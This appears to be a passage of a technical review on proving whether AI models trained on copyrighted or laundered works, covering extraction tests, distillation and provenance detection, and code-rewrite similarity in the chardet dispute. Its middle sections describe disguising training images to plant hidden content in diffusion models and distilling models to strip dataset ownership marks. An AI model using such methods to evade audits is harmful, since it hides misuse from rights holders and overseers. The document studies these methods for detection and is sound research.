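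Liu and colleagues tried to rule out the web as a source. They searched two collections of web text, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for each book's 50 longest extracted passages. About 61% of the passages, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. They also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies.

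That conclusion depends heavily on exact matching. When differences in capital letters and punctuation were ignored, only about 13% of the passages longer than 150 words were missing from the web collections. So most of the longest passages were on the web in nearly the same form, and the missing ones may be on pages that the collections left out. More popular books also produced higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70, which fits learning from the web as well as from books. Even if a model did train on a complete book, extraction can't show whether the developer pirated it or bought it. Anthropic, for example, bought and scanned millions of printed books.

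The uncertainty matters less for obscure works. If a model reproduces 200 consecutive words from a novel that few people have quoted online, those quotations are an unlikely source.

### When nothing comes out

Llama 3.1 70B was certainly trained on *Sandman Slim*, yet its coverage of the book at a 1% threshold was only 0.4%. Failing to extract a work is therefore poor evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 50 to 800 tokens, Llama's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

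Ahmed and colleagues tested the systems on one novel that came out in July 2025, after all four had finished training. As expected, no system could continue it. But none of them could continue Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 novel that is in Books3 and was therefore widely available to developers. The test gave the same result for a book the systems can't have seen and one they may well have trained on.

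These results may not apply to newer systems either. All the commercial models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. When Ahmed and colleagues published their findings, the method still worked on some of the four systems, though Anthropic had already removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app. Even the July 2026 paper by Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used older models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Newer models don't necessarily memorise less. Among Meta's models of similar size, Llama 3 memorised more of particular books than Llama 2, which memorised more than Llama 1.

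None of these studies trained a model on rewritten books. A model trained only on rewrites might recite one of them, but under these studies' scoring that would be a failed extraction unless the rewrite kept long runs of the author's words. For the many books that a model hardly memorises, extraction would give the same result whether the developer had trained on the original, laundered it or never used it. For a famous book, the model might have learned the original words from web pages even if the developer had carefully laundered its own copy. Extraction would then show that the model had trained on those words, but not that the developer had laundered the book.

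## Disguised training images and models trained on other models' outputs

A model trained on a disguised picture can still learn to reproduce the hidden original, whereas a model trained on a rewritten book is unlikely to reproduce the original text. In distillation, the final model trains only on another model's outputs, not on the protected material or a rewritten version of it.

### How a disguise works

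Diffusion models learn to make pictures by predicting the noise added to training images. Doing this pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion first uses a network called an encoder to compress each image into a much shorter code. The generator trains only on these codes. To make a new picture, it produces a code, and a second network, the decoder, turns that code into pixels.

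Developers normally take a ready-made encoder and leave it unchanged while they train the generator. The disguises that Lu and colleagues make depend on this. They start with a protected image *c* and a harmless base image *b*, then search for the disguise *d* that gives the lowest value of

α · D₁(*b*, *d*) + D₂(E(*c*), E(*d*))

where E is the encoder, D₁ measures how different two images look, and D₂ measures how far apart two codes are. The weight α sets the balance. If it is too low, the protected image shows through. If it is too high, the disguise looks harmless but the generator learns little about the protected image from it.

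Most of the experiments used textual inversion, a technique that teaches an existing generator a new concept from three to five pictures without changing its weights. Lu and colleagues hid a letter "A" in photographs of a water bottle, Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in line drawings of houses, and the style of *The Starry Night* in pictures that looked like watercolours. In each case, the generator produced the hidden content after training only on the disguised images, but not after training on the base images.

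The letter was easy to hide in any photograph. Disguising *Sunflowers* as a house worked only when the house stood against a blurred copy of the painting, and failed with a white background. So the method can't disguise every picture as any other, and an attentive inspector might wonder about the blurred background.

In a harder test, Lu and colleagues mixed 100 disguises (five images, each copied twenty times) with 1,000 ordinary photographs of faces, and 3 of the 20 pictures they then generated contained the hidden letter. The disguises were one in eleven of the training images, a far larger share than anything has in a web-scale dataset. They did not determine how many disguises a large training run would need.

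### What an inspection can establish

Searching a dataset can show that it contains a protected image. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a court let a claim proceed in 2023 after artists used a search site to find their works in LAION-5B, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion. But a search that finds nothing shows only that the dataset holds no recognisable copy.

An auditor who suspects a disguise can compare the encoder's codes for the images instead of the images themselves. Lu and colleagues compute the code of the protected image, search the training set for images with similar codes, and run each suspect through the encoder and then the decoder. An ordinary image comes out nearly unchanged, while a disguise comes out looking like the work it hides. In their tests, which included only ten disguises, comparing codes was enough to find all of them with no false positives.

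An auditor who doesn't have the protected image can still flag images that change a lot when they pass through the encoder and decoder, but this test worked less consistently. The table shows its results on a mix of the disguised images and 100 ordinary photographs.

| Hidden content | Ordinary photographs wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Letter "A" | 42 | 0.755 |
| *Sunflowers* | 2 | 0.993 |
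| Style of *The Starry Night* | 0 | 1.000 |

The letter covers a small part of the image, so recovering it changes the image no more than ordinary compression does. The researchers set each threshold just low enough to catch all of their own disguises, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

They then tried to build a disguise that would pass through the encoder and decoder unchanged, but the generator no longer learned the letter from it. This is expected because the same decoder draws the generator's pictures. If a code decodes to a plain water bottle, the generator learns to make plain water bottles. The check is therefore hard to evade, but the auditor needs the training set and has to know which encoder the developer used, and black-box access provides neither.

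Lu and colleagues also propose that the law count "acknowledgment" as a form of access. In their terms, a training image acknowledges a protected one if the two have similar codes, even if they look nothing alike. But similar codes don't prove copying, since somebody else's photograph of the same building from the same spot might also have a similar code. Even a genuine disguise doesn't prove that the developer meant to hide anything, because a crawler could collect disguises that a stranger had posted online.

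*CopyrightShield* (2024) proposes a defence against a related attack, SilentBadDiffusion, whose training images carry infringing features but no copy of the protected picture. The defence finds the suspicious images, removes them and retrains the model. This helps developers who want clean data, but it gives rights holders no evidence against other developers.

### Marks that identify a dataset

The owner of a whole dataset can mark or fingerprint it before it is copied, so that models trained on it can be recognised. This is called dataset ownership verification. Canaries and text watermarks do this for text. Most of the other methods are for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides these methods into three kinds.

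A backdoor mark trains a model to make a mistake that only the dataset's owner knows to look for. The owner might put a small checkerboard patch on some of the images and label all of them "plane". A model trained on the dataset will tend to classify any image with the patch as a plane, and an unrelated model almost never will. More careful versions keep the labels correct to avoid detection. *X-Mark* (2026) applies the idea to medical images and uses a paired t-test to check whether the model's predictions shift consistently when the mark is present.

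The drawback is that licensed users get the backdoor too. Non-poisoning marks avoid this by changing the images so slightly that the model's confidence shifts but its answers don't, so the owner needs a statistical test over many images to detect the difference. Fingerprinting leaves the images unchanged and, much like membership inference, checks for the unusual confidence a model shows on its own training data. It works on datasets that are already public, but *HoneyImage* (2025) warns that membership inference often has high false positive and false negative rates.

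Some marks also carry over into generated pictures. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models' outputs keep statistical features of their training images. Its test identified offending models with 100% accuracy when marked images made up more than 5% of the training data, and it still worked at 1%, though few individual artists could supply even that share.

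### Passing on the knowledge without the marks

Zhu and colleagues noticed that all of these marks share two properties. A mark must be unique to the dataset, or it would implicate models that weren't trained on it, and it must be subtle enough not to spoil normal use. Ordinary pictures from elsewhere will therefore rarely trigger it.

Their evasion method relies on this. A teacher model trains on the protected dataset and learns both the task and the mark. The teacher then classifies a collection of unrelated pictures, and a student model trains only on those pictures and the teacher's answers. None of the pictures contains the patch, so the student learns to recognise planes without learning to call everything with a patch a plane. As precautions, Zhu and colleagues keep only pictures on which the teacher agrees with an independent model, and they train the student to ignore odd patterns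 that sway the teacher.

They tested eleven verification methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. A backdoor counts as detected if it works more than 30% of the time. The other methods count as detecting use when the *p*-value is below 0.01. These are five of the eleven:

| Method | Kind | CIFAR-10, teacher | CIFAR-10, student | Tiny ImageNet, teacher | Tiny ImageNet, student |
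|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Backdoor | 100% | 1.4% | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Narcissus | Backdoor | 87.3% | 4.6% | 57.5% | 12.3% |
| Isotope | Non-poisoning | *p* = 0.003 | *p* = 0.28 | *p* = 0.002 | *p* = 0.17 |
| Dataset Inference | Fingerprint | *p* = 0.002 | *p* = 0.48 | *p* = 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | *p* = 0.45 |
| MeFA | Fingerprint | *p* = 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | *p* = 1.00 | *p* = 6 × 10⁻²⁷ | *p* = 1.00 |

All eleven methods identified the teacher on both datasets, but none identified the student. The fingerprints failed because the student had lost the teacher's overconfidence. The teacher's loss was more than 1,000 times as high on new images as on training images, while the student's was typically less than twice as high. Nine earlier evasion techniques had each failed against at least one method, which is partly why the fingerprints had seemed robust.

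The student was 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the teacher on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 3.1 points less accurate on Tiny ImageNet. On facial expressions and medical scans, which look less like the unrelated pictures, the gap ranged from about 2 to nearly 6 points, which could be a serious problem for a medical product.

Zhu and colleagues also tested what an owner who knows about the evasion could do. In one test, the owner knew where the student's pictures would come from and relabelled 500 photographs of tench, a fish, as planes. The student classified tench as planes 17.4% of the time, which is still below the detection threshold. In another, the owner used a backdoor designed to survive the transfer from teacher to student. At its strongest setting, it worked 94% of the time on the student but also 93% of the time on a model that had never trained on the dataset, so relying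 on it would lead to false accusations against innocent developers.

These were small classifiers, and a large image generator or language model might not lose its marks as completely. Still, the result means that a missing mark is poor evidence that a developer didn't use a dataset.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *DIPBox*, arguing that a copy of a dataset that is equally useful for training must keep measurable traces of the original. Their test compares the two at several levels, from single images to the overall distribution, using the suspect model and, where possible, a sample of the suspect dataset. Across 320 altered datasets and 590 models, its true positive rate was at least 25% higher than that of earlier methods, and evading it took either a substantial loss of usefulness or a lot of extra computation.

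The two findings are compatible. Dong and colleagues studied dataset copies that someone had filtered, mixed with other data or regenerated with an image model. Zhu and colleagues' student model does not train on any version of the dataset, so there may be no altered copy to compare.

Dong and colleagues also looked for copying in public collections of brain tumour scans. One dataset, whose licence forbids commercial use and derivatives, shared between 49% and 100% of its images with four others. They first say it was apparently repackaged into those four, but they also note that it went online after them and may itself consist of older material, so even exact duplicates don't show who copied whom.

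### Chains of synthetic text

Distillation works much the same way in language models, except that the teacher writes the training text instead of labelling pictures. Mukherjee and Chang assume a series of such steps in their argument about laundering. They acknowledge that a model trained naively on only its own outputs gets worse over generations, but filtering and feedback can limit the damage.

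Long chains of models and datasets built on one another are already common. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads technical reports, dataset descriptions and code to trace which models and datasets went into a language model. For four well-documented releases, the agent found 1,060 dependencies, in chains up to eight steps long. Some of these surprised the developers. The maths data for SmolLM3, an open model, had passed through a filter that traced back to Meta's Llama, so Llama's licence terms might matter to people who had never used Llama.

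A chain is weak evidence of laundering on its own, because honest developers have chains too. The count is a minimum, since the agent can find only what somebody disclosed. Adhikesaven and colleagues add that filtering, rewriting and similar steps leave little or no trace in a model's weights. Without records, it may be impossible to reconstruct those links.

### Testing whether a model was distilled

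Training on another model's outputs can leave a stronger trace, and several groups have tried to detect it. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, apply the reference-model test to distillation, using an earlier version of the suspect model as the reference. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and compute

score = loss of earlier version − loss of later version

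Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.7 between versions, and the loss on teacher B's answers falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues trained 19 small student models, each on the outputs of one of three teachers, and the method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. For one student that they checked during training, 32 of the teacher's answers were enough for a correct match. The method also picked the right teacher, DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates for seven public models known to have trained on its outputs.

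Picking a teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether distillation took place at all. To decide that, they set a threshold on the gap between the top two candidates' scores, then tested it with and without the true teacher on the list.

| Test | Correct verdicts | Wrong teacher named after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Their own students, familiar teacher | 63 of 76 | 0 of 19 |
| Their own students, unfamiliar teacher | 46 of 76 | 5 of 19 |
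| Public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 26 of 28 | 0 of 7 |

The third column uses a stricter rule: two sets of questions must both point clearly to the same teacher. Even so, when the researchers set the threshold without any students of the teacher in question, the method identified the wrong teacher in about a quarter of cases. A launderer might well have used a teacher that the tester has never studied.

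The method also relies on the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate text that some models write before answering. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method did not identify the teacher of any of the seven models. Many commercial services hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Rawat and colleagues did not test what happens when a second model rewrites the teacher's answers before training, as a launderer would probably have it do. They say the student might then resemble the teacher, the rewriter, a mixture of the two, or neither.

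They applied the method to disputed models as well, and found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek-R1 and that DeepSeek-R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1 or an earlier version of QwQ. They call these findings preliminary. (One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.)

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short preliminary study, tried rewriting. They trained 50 small models on a teacher model's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. Single questions gave only weak evidence, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.67. With 500 questions pooled, the test correctly classified every distilled and independent suspect at a significance level of 0.02.

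Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning weakened the signal, more so when a different model did the paraphrasing, but the test still flagged every suspect at the 0.05 level. This part of the study used only 20 comparison models per group, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 1/21, or about 0.048.

The innocent models in this study are also easy to recognize as innocent because they were trained on reference answers. An innocent developer today might have trained a model, with permission, on the reasoning of a model other than the teacher. The study didn't include such models, so its false positive rate may not apply to them. Chen and Du also assume that the auditor can copy the suspect's training procedure and has questions the suspect trained on, perhaps from the teacher's usage logs.

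*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) might help when the logs are missing. It found that a distilled model chooses many more words with near certainty when answering questions it trained on than when answering new ones.

### Testing whether a model descends from another

A developer can also fine-tune somebody else's model and claim to have trained it from scratch. The new model then retains whatever the original had memorised. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same random prompts and counting how often they produce the same next token. It classifies the suspected copy as derived from the original only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspected copy agrees with any of a set of unrelated control models.

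On more than 600 public models, the test was correct in 90–95% of the cases where it flagged one model as derived from another, and it detected 80–90% of the derived models. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues did not consider developers who try to evade the test.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained separately on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendant, and they warn that such comparisons can therefore mislead. To guard against this, the unrelated control models would have to include some trained on much the same data as the alleged parent, but a tester may not know which models those are.

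Their own test, like the newspaper's hidden string, relies on a random draw. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models memorize examples seen late in training slightly better than early ones. The parent's developer can therefore check whether the suspect's loss on the original training examples tends to be lower for those that came later in the order. If the suspect is unrelated to the parent, any such correlation is due to chance, and the developer can calculate the exact probability of one that strong.

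Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, and the *p*-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. They could also test text alone, without querying the suspect model. This took several hundred thousand tokens, or only a few hundred if they repeated the last part of the parent model's training on reshuffled data.

This is the soundest of these tests, but only someone who has the ordered training record can run it. It is also better suited to models that inherit the parent's weights than to students trained only on the parent's outputs. Those students start from other weights, so there is less reason to expect traces of the training order to survive in them.

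A novelist who wants to connect a book to the third model in a chain has a harder task than any of these researchers. She must show that the first model trained on the book, the second on the first's outputs, and the third on the second's. If a test detected each step 80% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would detect all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Even if she proved all three steps, the third model might have learned only mathematics from the second, and nothing from the book.

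## Telling rewritten text and code from independent work

The tests described so far are meant to determine what a model was trained on. When a model or agent rewrites a work directly, there may be no training to detect, and the rights holder can compare the result with the original. But two journalists who cover the same flood will write similar articles, so the comparison has to distinguish signs of copying from similarities that would exist anyway.

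### Copying a story without its words

Literal copying reproduces a work's words. Non-literal copying restates its plot, characters or structure in new words, and it can also infringe. Most research on language models measured only literal copying until 2024, when Chen and colleagues published CopyBench, which measures both.

CopyBench tested literal copying by giving each model 200 words from one of 16 popular novels and comparing its continuation with the next 50 words of the book. For non-literal copying, it used 118 novels that have CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 listed about 20 events from each guide's plot summary, and the model under test then wrote an "original" story that began with one of those events. Another model counted how many of the novel's events appeared in the story, and a text search looked for the names of the novel's characters, leaving out any that were in the prompt.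 A story counted as copying if it contained more than five events or more than three characters from the novel.

| Model | Literal copying | Copied events | Copied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, aligned version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 70B with a phrase filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
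| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The phrase filter blocks any word that would complete a phrase found in the protected books. It removed 94% of the literal copying but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, literal copying fell while the copying of both events and characters rose. Someone who searched only for shared phrases would have concluded that the newer model copied less.

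A rewritten novel usually keeps its events, so a model trained only on surrogates might retell a book without producing any of its sentences. But a retelling is weaker evidence of training than a page reproduced word for word, because a model can learn a plot from a study guide, which is also where the lists of events came from. The prompts also supplied an opening event, and some later events may follow naturally from it. Human checkers found that about a third of the automatically counted event matches were wrong.

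The main results include no negative controls, such as novels published after the models' training, so they don't show how often an independently written story would cross the threshold of five events. Character names are less likely to match by chance, but they are also the easiest for a launderer to change.

These models are now old, but GPT-4.1 also retold part of *A Game of Thrones* in the extraction tests of 2025.

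### When the user supplies the work

Anyone who has the text of a novel can paste it into a model and ask for a new version, even if the model hasn't memorised the book. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, tested whether a copyright notice in the pasted text changes how models respond. Each of their 43,200 queries asked a model to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate a passage from a book, film script, news article or software documentation. The passages carried their original notice, the words "All rights reserved" or no notice.

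The six models mostly did as the user asked and rarely refused. When asked to repeat or extract text, they scored between 50% and 86% on a measure of shared wording, even when the notice said the text was protected. Their paraphrases and translations usually stayed close to the meaning of the original. Two simple changes to the queries made the models more careful.

Refusing would often be wrong. A novelist may paste in her own chapter, and a student may want a private translation of an article. A copyright notice shows that somebody owns the text, but not whether the user is the owner or has permission, so a low refusal rate doesn't measure how much infringement takes place.

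Moumoula and colleagues (2026) asked five coding agents to rewrite software released under copyleft licences, and all 69 runs produced a rewrite. Those licences allow modification, and no prompt mentioned evading a licence, so the agents had no obvious reason to refuse. Moumoula and colleagues conclude that a policy of refusing requests made with bad intentions would not apply here, because giving a project a new architecture is ordinary work. They think the most useful thing a provider can offer is a record of the session.

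### Rewriting for compliance

Companies also rewrite protected text to avoid infringing. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a system that removes long quotations from a model's answers. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that can show whether a string of characters probably appears in a collection without storing the collection itself. A lookup occasionally gives a false match, but it never misses a string that is in the index.

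BloomScrub checks each answer against an index of protected articles. If it finds a quotation above a set length, another model rewrites the answer to remove it, and the system checks again. If the quotation is still there after several attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on two collections of news articles so that it would tend to recite them. Before rewriting, about a fifth of its answers contained a quotation longer than 100 characters. Rewriting the answers cut this share to 0.0% on one collection and 0.1% on the other. Between 6% and 11% of answers still contained a quotation longer than 50 characters, and many of these quotations included a long name that is hard to rephrase. Refusing to give those answers brought that share to zero. The model answered factual questions about the articles almost exactly as well as before.

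This serves a newspaper's interests because the answer gives readers the facts without the newspaper's wording. But a developer who trained on the articles without permission could put such a system in front of the model to hide the copying. Extraction research usually looks for passages of at least 37 words, or roughly 200 characters. An extraction test run through the public service would therefore find almost nothing, however much the underlying model had memorised.

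The output would look the same whether the developer wanted to comply or to conceal, but the developer's files might help to tell the two apart. Building the index requires a copy of the articles, so a court's expert could look up an article in the index to see whether the developer had it. Finding it would prove access but not training, because an honest developer would need the same copy for screening. The expert would also have to find out whether the developer obtained the articles before or after training the model.

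Zhang, Yu and colleagues say that removing quotations is necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody has found a way to guarantee against non-literal copying. This may matter little for a news report, which has thin copyright protection, but a novel treated the same way could still infringe.

### Clean rooms

Software companies had to prove that their code was independent long before language models existed. A program designed to be compatible with another can't avoid resembling it, so the company selling it tries to show that its programmers had no chance to copy. In a clean room process, one team writes a specification of the original program and a second team writes the new code using only that specification. If the company's records show that the second team received nothing else from the original, any similarity must come from the specification, the task or coincidence.

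According to Moumoula and colleagues, the court in *Computer Associates v. Altai* found that a rewrite produced in this way did not infringe. The filtering that the case calls for also removes anything dictated by efficiency or outside requirements. For example, some text files begin with a marker that identifies their encoding. Any sensible encoding detector looks for that marker first, so this similarity between two detectors does not legally count as copying. How a detector divides its work into parts and passes results between them is less constrained, so those choices could remain after the filtering.

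A company that uses a coding agent can control the workspace and log what the agent opens, but it can't control what the underlying model saw in training. Moumoula and colleagues say that anyone who claims to have run a clean room with an agent should state this limit.

In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker suggests that an AI can act as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the person responsible for the new code. That seems plausible if the model has never seen the original code. But if the original is a popular public library, the model probably saw it in training and so wouldn't be neutral.

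Protected material can also pass into a rewrite through the specification. Hu and colleagues had agents try to rebuild 29 programs without seeing the source code. When the agents were given only a description of each program's purpose, no rebuilt program passed the tests. With a detailed description of how each program behaves, 24 of the 29 passed completely. A working replacement therefore needs a detailed specification, and the more closely an agent bases it on the old code, the more likely it is to include the original author's choices.

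### The chardet dispute

The argument over chardet was about how far a measurement of similarity can replace a clean room. Mark Pilgrim released the library in 2006 and withdrew from public life online in 2011. Blanchard had maintained it for more than a decade when he published version 7.0.0, which Claude wrote, in early March 2026.

Pilgrim came back to object that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. In his complaint, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, he said it made no difference that they called their work a complete rewrite, because they had had "ample exposure" to the original. He added that using a code generator did not give them any extra rights.

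Blanchard agreed that there had been no clean room in the traditional sense. He argued that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that the new code doesn't derive from the old, and that he could show this by measuring the result. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. He then ran JPlag, a tool universities use to catch plagiarism. JPlag reduces a program to a sequence of structural units, or tokens, ignoring names, comments and layout, and reports how much of the sequence also appears in another program. The highest similarity between version 7.0.0 and the release before it was 1.29%. Earlier releases had mostly scored between 80% and 93% against each other.

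In a longer account, Blanchard listed all 47 tokens that JPlag had matched. They were in three places: a block of import statements, which load other code; the standard code for a command-line program; and a list of language codes that the tool had confused with something unrelated. He bases his claim that nothing protectable would survive the filtering in *Altai* on these matches.

Blanchard's figures also show how a similarity score can mislead. The average similarity between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 was only 3.3%, because he had added a lot of new material. But the maximum was 80%, because the detection code had not changed, and he accepts that version 6.0.0 still derived from the original. Someone who cited only the average could have presented version 6.0.0 as a new program.

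Blanchard also points out that Git, which records changes to the code, attributes no line of version 7.0.0 to Pilgrim. This is limited evidence of independent work, because Git credits a line to whoever last changed it. A program paraphrased line by line would also show none of the original author's lines.

The evidence about access is much less favourable to Blanchard. Claude could describe the old library's design from memory in some detail, although it got parts of the structure wrong and invented names for things that have none in the code. Its subagents also read an old source file of 567 lines, of which Git attributes 510 to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim. Blanchard calls that session the biggest exposure, but says that Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier and that the session concerned only compatibility with older versions. He also had Claude consult three other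 files, which he says were almost entirely his own work.

Pilgrim's objection is about access and Blanchard's answer is about similarity, so both can be right about the facts. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, explains why low similarity does not fully answer Pilgrim's objection. If an AI had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the measured similarity would be very low, yet most people would say the translation derived from the original. Corbet also thinks a new library called "detectchar" with the same features would have annoyed far fewer people.

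Outside commentators have mostly favoured Blanchard, though not by much. Willison leaned towards calling the rewrite legitimate but found both sides' arguments credible. Richard Fontana saw no current basis for requiring the LGPL, and Meeker thinks he was probably right about the copyright. Meeker also calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts and says the shared name is mainly a trademark matter.

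According to chardet's *Changelog*, the project moved on 24 March to 0BSD, a licence that doesn't require users to credit the author. This avoids the question of whether anybody can own copyright in code that an AI wrote. It doesn't affect Pilgrim's complaint, because someone who has copied code can't fix that by releasing it under a looser licence.

### What a low similarity score is worth

A score of 1.29% would be good evidence of independent work if agents that had the original rarely scored so low. Moumoula and colleagues tested this in a study published in November 2026. They took six copyleft Python projects, including a face-swapping tool and a program that translates scientific papers, and left each original in the agent's workspace. The agent rewrote the project and repaired its version until it passed five or six tests of behaviour, or until the agent gave up. Nobody edited the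 code by hand.

In the first part of the study, five agents rewrote one project under three kinds of instruction. The median JPlag similarity was 64% when the agents kept the original layout, 51% when they changed the programming style and 22% when they redesigned the project from the ground up. JPlag therefore still works on rewrites that stay close to the original. In the second part, three agents redesigned each of the six projects three times, producing 54 ground-up rewrites.

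Of those 54, 42 scored below 25% similarity, and 34 of the 42 passed all the behaviour tests. Six scored below 5%. Unrelated pairs of rewrites, taken from different projects, scored as high as 10.5%. By that standard, JPlag could not tell 22 of the 54 rewrites from unrelated code. The 1.29% reported for chardet is in the same range, so it is equally consistent with an independent program and a rewrite made while looking at the original.

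No agreed score separates copied programs from independent ones, and the researchers chose the 25% cutoff themselves. They also averaged the two directions of comparison (how much of the original appears in the rewrite, and the reverse). If they had used the higher of the two, 35 rewrites would have scored below 25% instead of 42. A low score would not prove independence even with a different cutoff or the higher of the two scores.

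The scores also varied widely between runs with the same setup. Claude's three redesigns of algo, a program for setting up private networks, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Across the 54 rewrites, differences between repeated runs with the same project, agent and instructions accounted for 61% of the variance in similarity. Project accounted for 14%, the combination of project and agent for 25%, and agent alone for almost nothing.

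Whoever publishes a rewrite can choose which attempt to publish. In all 18 combinations of project and agent, the lowest score among the three attempts was 17.2% or less. A typical attempt took about 50 minutes, including repairs. A reader who sees one low score can't tell whether it came from the only attempt or the best of several. Moumoula and colleagues recommend asking how many attempts there were and how the publisher chose among them.

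### What the task itself dictates

A rewrite that removes shared code may still keep other traces of the original. Moumoula and colleagues compared the outside libraries each program used and distinctive details such as unusual strings, numbers and settings. The rewrites kept 53.6% of the original's outside libraries and 47.7% of its distinctive details, while the other projects in the study shared only 9.8% and 12.7% of them. In this comparison, the traces seem to identify a rewrite quite well.

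But a face-swapping tool has to find faces and process images, and most programmers would use the same few libraries to do it. To measure this effect, one of the researchers wrote an independent implementation of each project from a description of what it does. The independent versions used 54% of the originals' libraries, the same share as the rewrites. They also shared 49.7% of a larger set of distinctive details with the originals, compared with 44.5% for the rewrites.

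Neither the libraries (AUC 0.45) nor the details (AUC 0.40) distinguished rewrites from independent implementations better than chance. With only six independent programs, the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the details is 0.15 to 0.67), so the test could have missed a modest signal.

The researchers acknowledge that the independent implementations are also the weakest part of the study. The person who wrote them had read the originals, which could have made them more similar to the originals than truly independent work would be. The implementations also had to score 0% on JPlag, which could have pushed the writer away from natural choices and made them less similar. The same person added code to them after seeing the first results. For the face-swapping tool, the rewrites shared more details with the original than the independent version did before this addition, but fewer afterward.

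The exception was algo, where all nine rewrites kept more of the program's distinctive details than the independent version did, by an average of 31.5 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because the independent version left out one of the program's functions, but the gap was still 25.8 points when the researchers compared only the part that both covered. So some rewrites may leave traces that the task doesn't explain. An examiner would need several independent versions by different people to identify those traces.

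Moumoula and colleagues also point to newer methods for recognising paraphrased code. Park and colleagues use style to detect code that a language model has paraphrased from a person's work, and Meeus and colleagues study models that reproduce the logic of their training code in different words. Both deal with pieces of code much smaller than a whole project. Style is also limited as evidence of copying now that models write much of everybody's code, because independent work may have the same style as a rewrite.

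### How similar independent programs are

Launder-Bench, which Hu and colleagues also published in November 2026, uses comparison with independent programs as its main test. They started from 282 real software projects, had an agent rebuild them from specifications without seeing the originals, and kept only the rebuilt versions that passed tests of the original's behaviour.

The benchmark tests whether a detector can tell if two programs have a common source and identify which of 20 candidate projects a rewrite came from. In both tasks, the alternatives include independent projects that serve the same purpose.

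For the second task, a detector that always names the closest candidate will always accuse somebody. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how similar independent projects are to the original and call the highest score the reference band:

band(*s*) = the highest score between *s* and any independent project of the same kind

where *s* is the original. A detector earns credit only if it ranks the true original first and the rewrite's score against the original is above the band.

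Suppose the original is a video player, and a detector gives four independently written players scores of 0.66, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.83 against it. The highest score, 0.83, is the band. The detector then scores three suspected rewrites.

| Suspect | Score against the original | Best score against the other 19 candidates | Original ranked first | Above the band | Credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.79 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
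| B | 0.80 | 0.76 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 0.85 | 0.87 | No | Yes | No |

The original is suspect B's best match on the list. But an independent player scored 0.83 against the same original, so B's score of 0.80 can't show that B was copied. B was in fact copied from the original, but an accuser who reported only the ranking would have had no evidence of that.

This happened often. These are the results for five of the eight detectors that could process every project:

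| Detector | Method | AUC | True source ranked first | Credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Compares word frequencies | 0.493 | 5% | 0% |
| AST surrogate | Compares the structure of the code | 0.558 | 5% | 1% |
| CodeBERT | Language model for code | 0.583 | 6% | 1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | Language model for code | 0.591 | 9% | 2% |
| UniXcoder | Language model for code | 0.661 | 22% | 1% |

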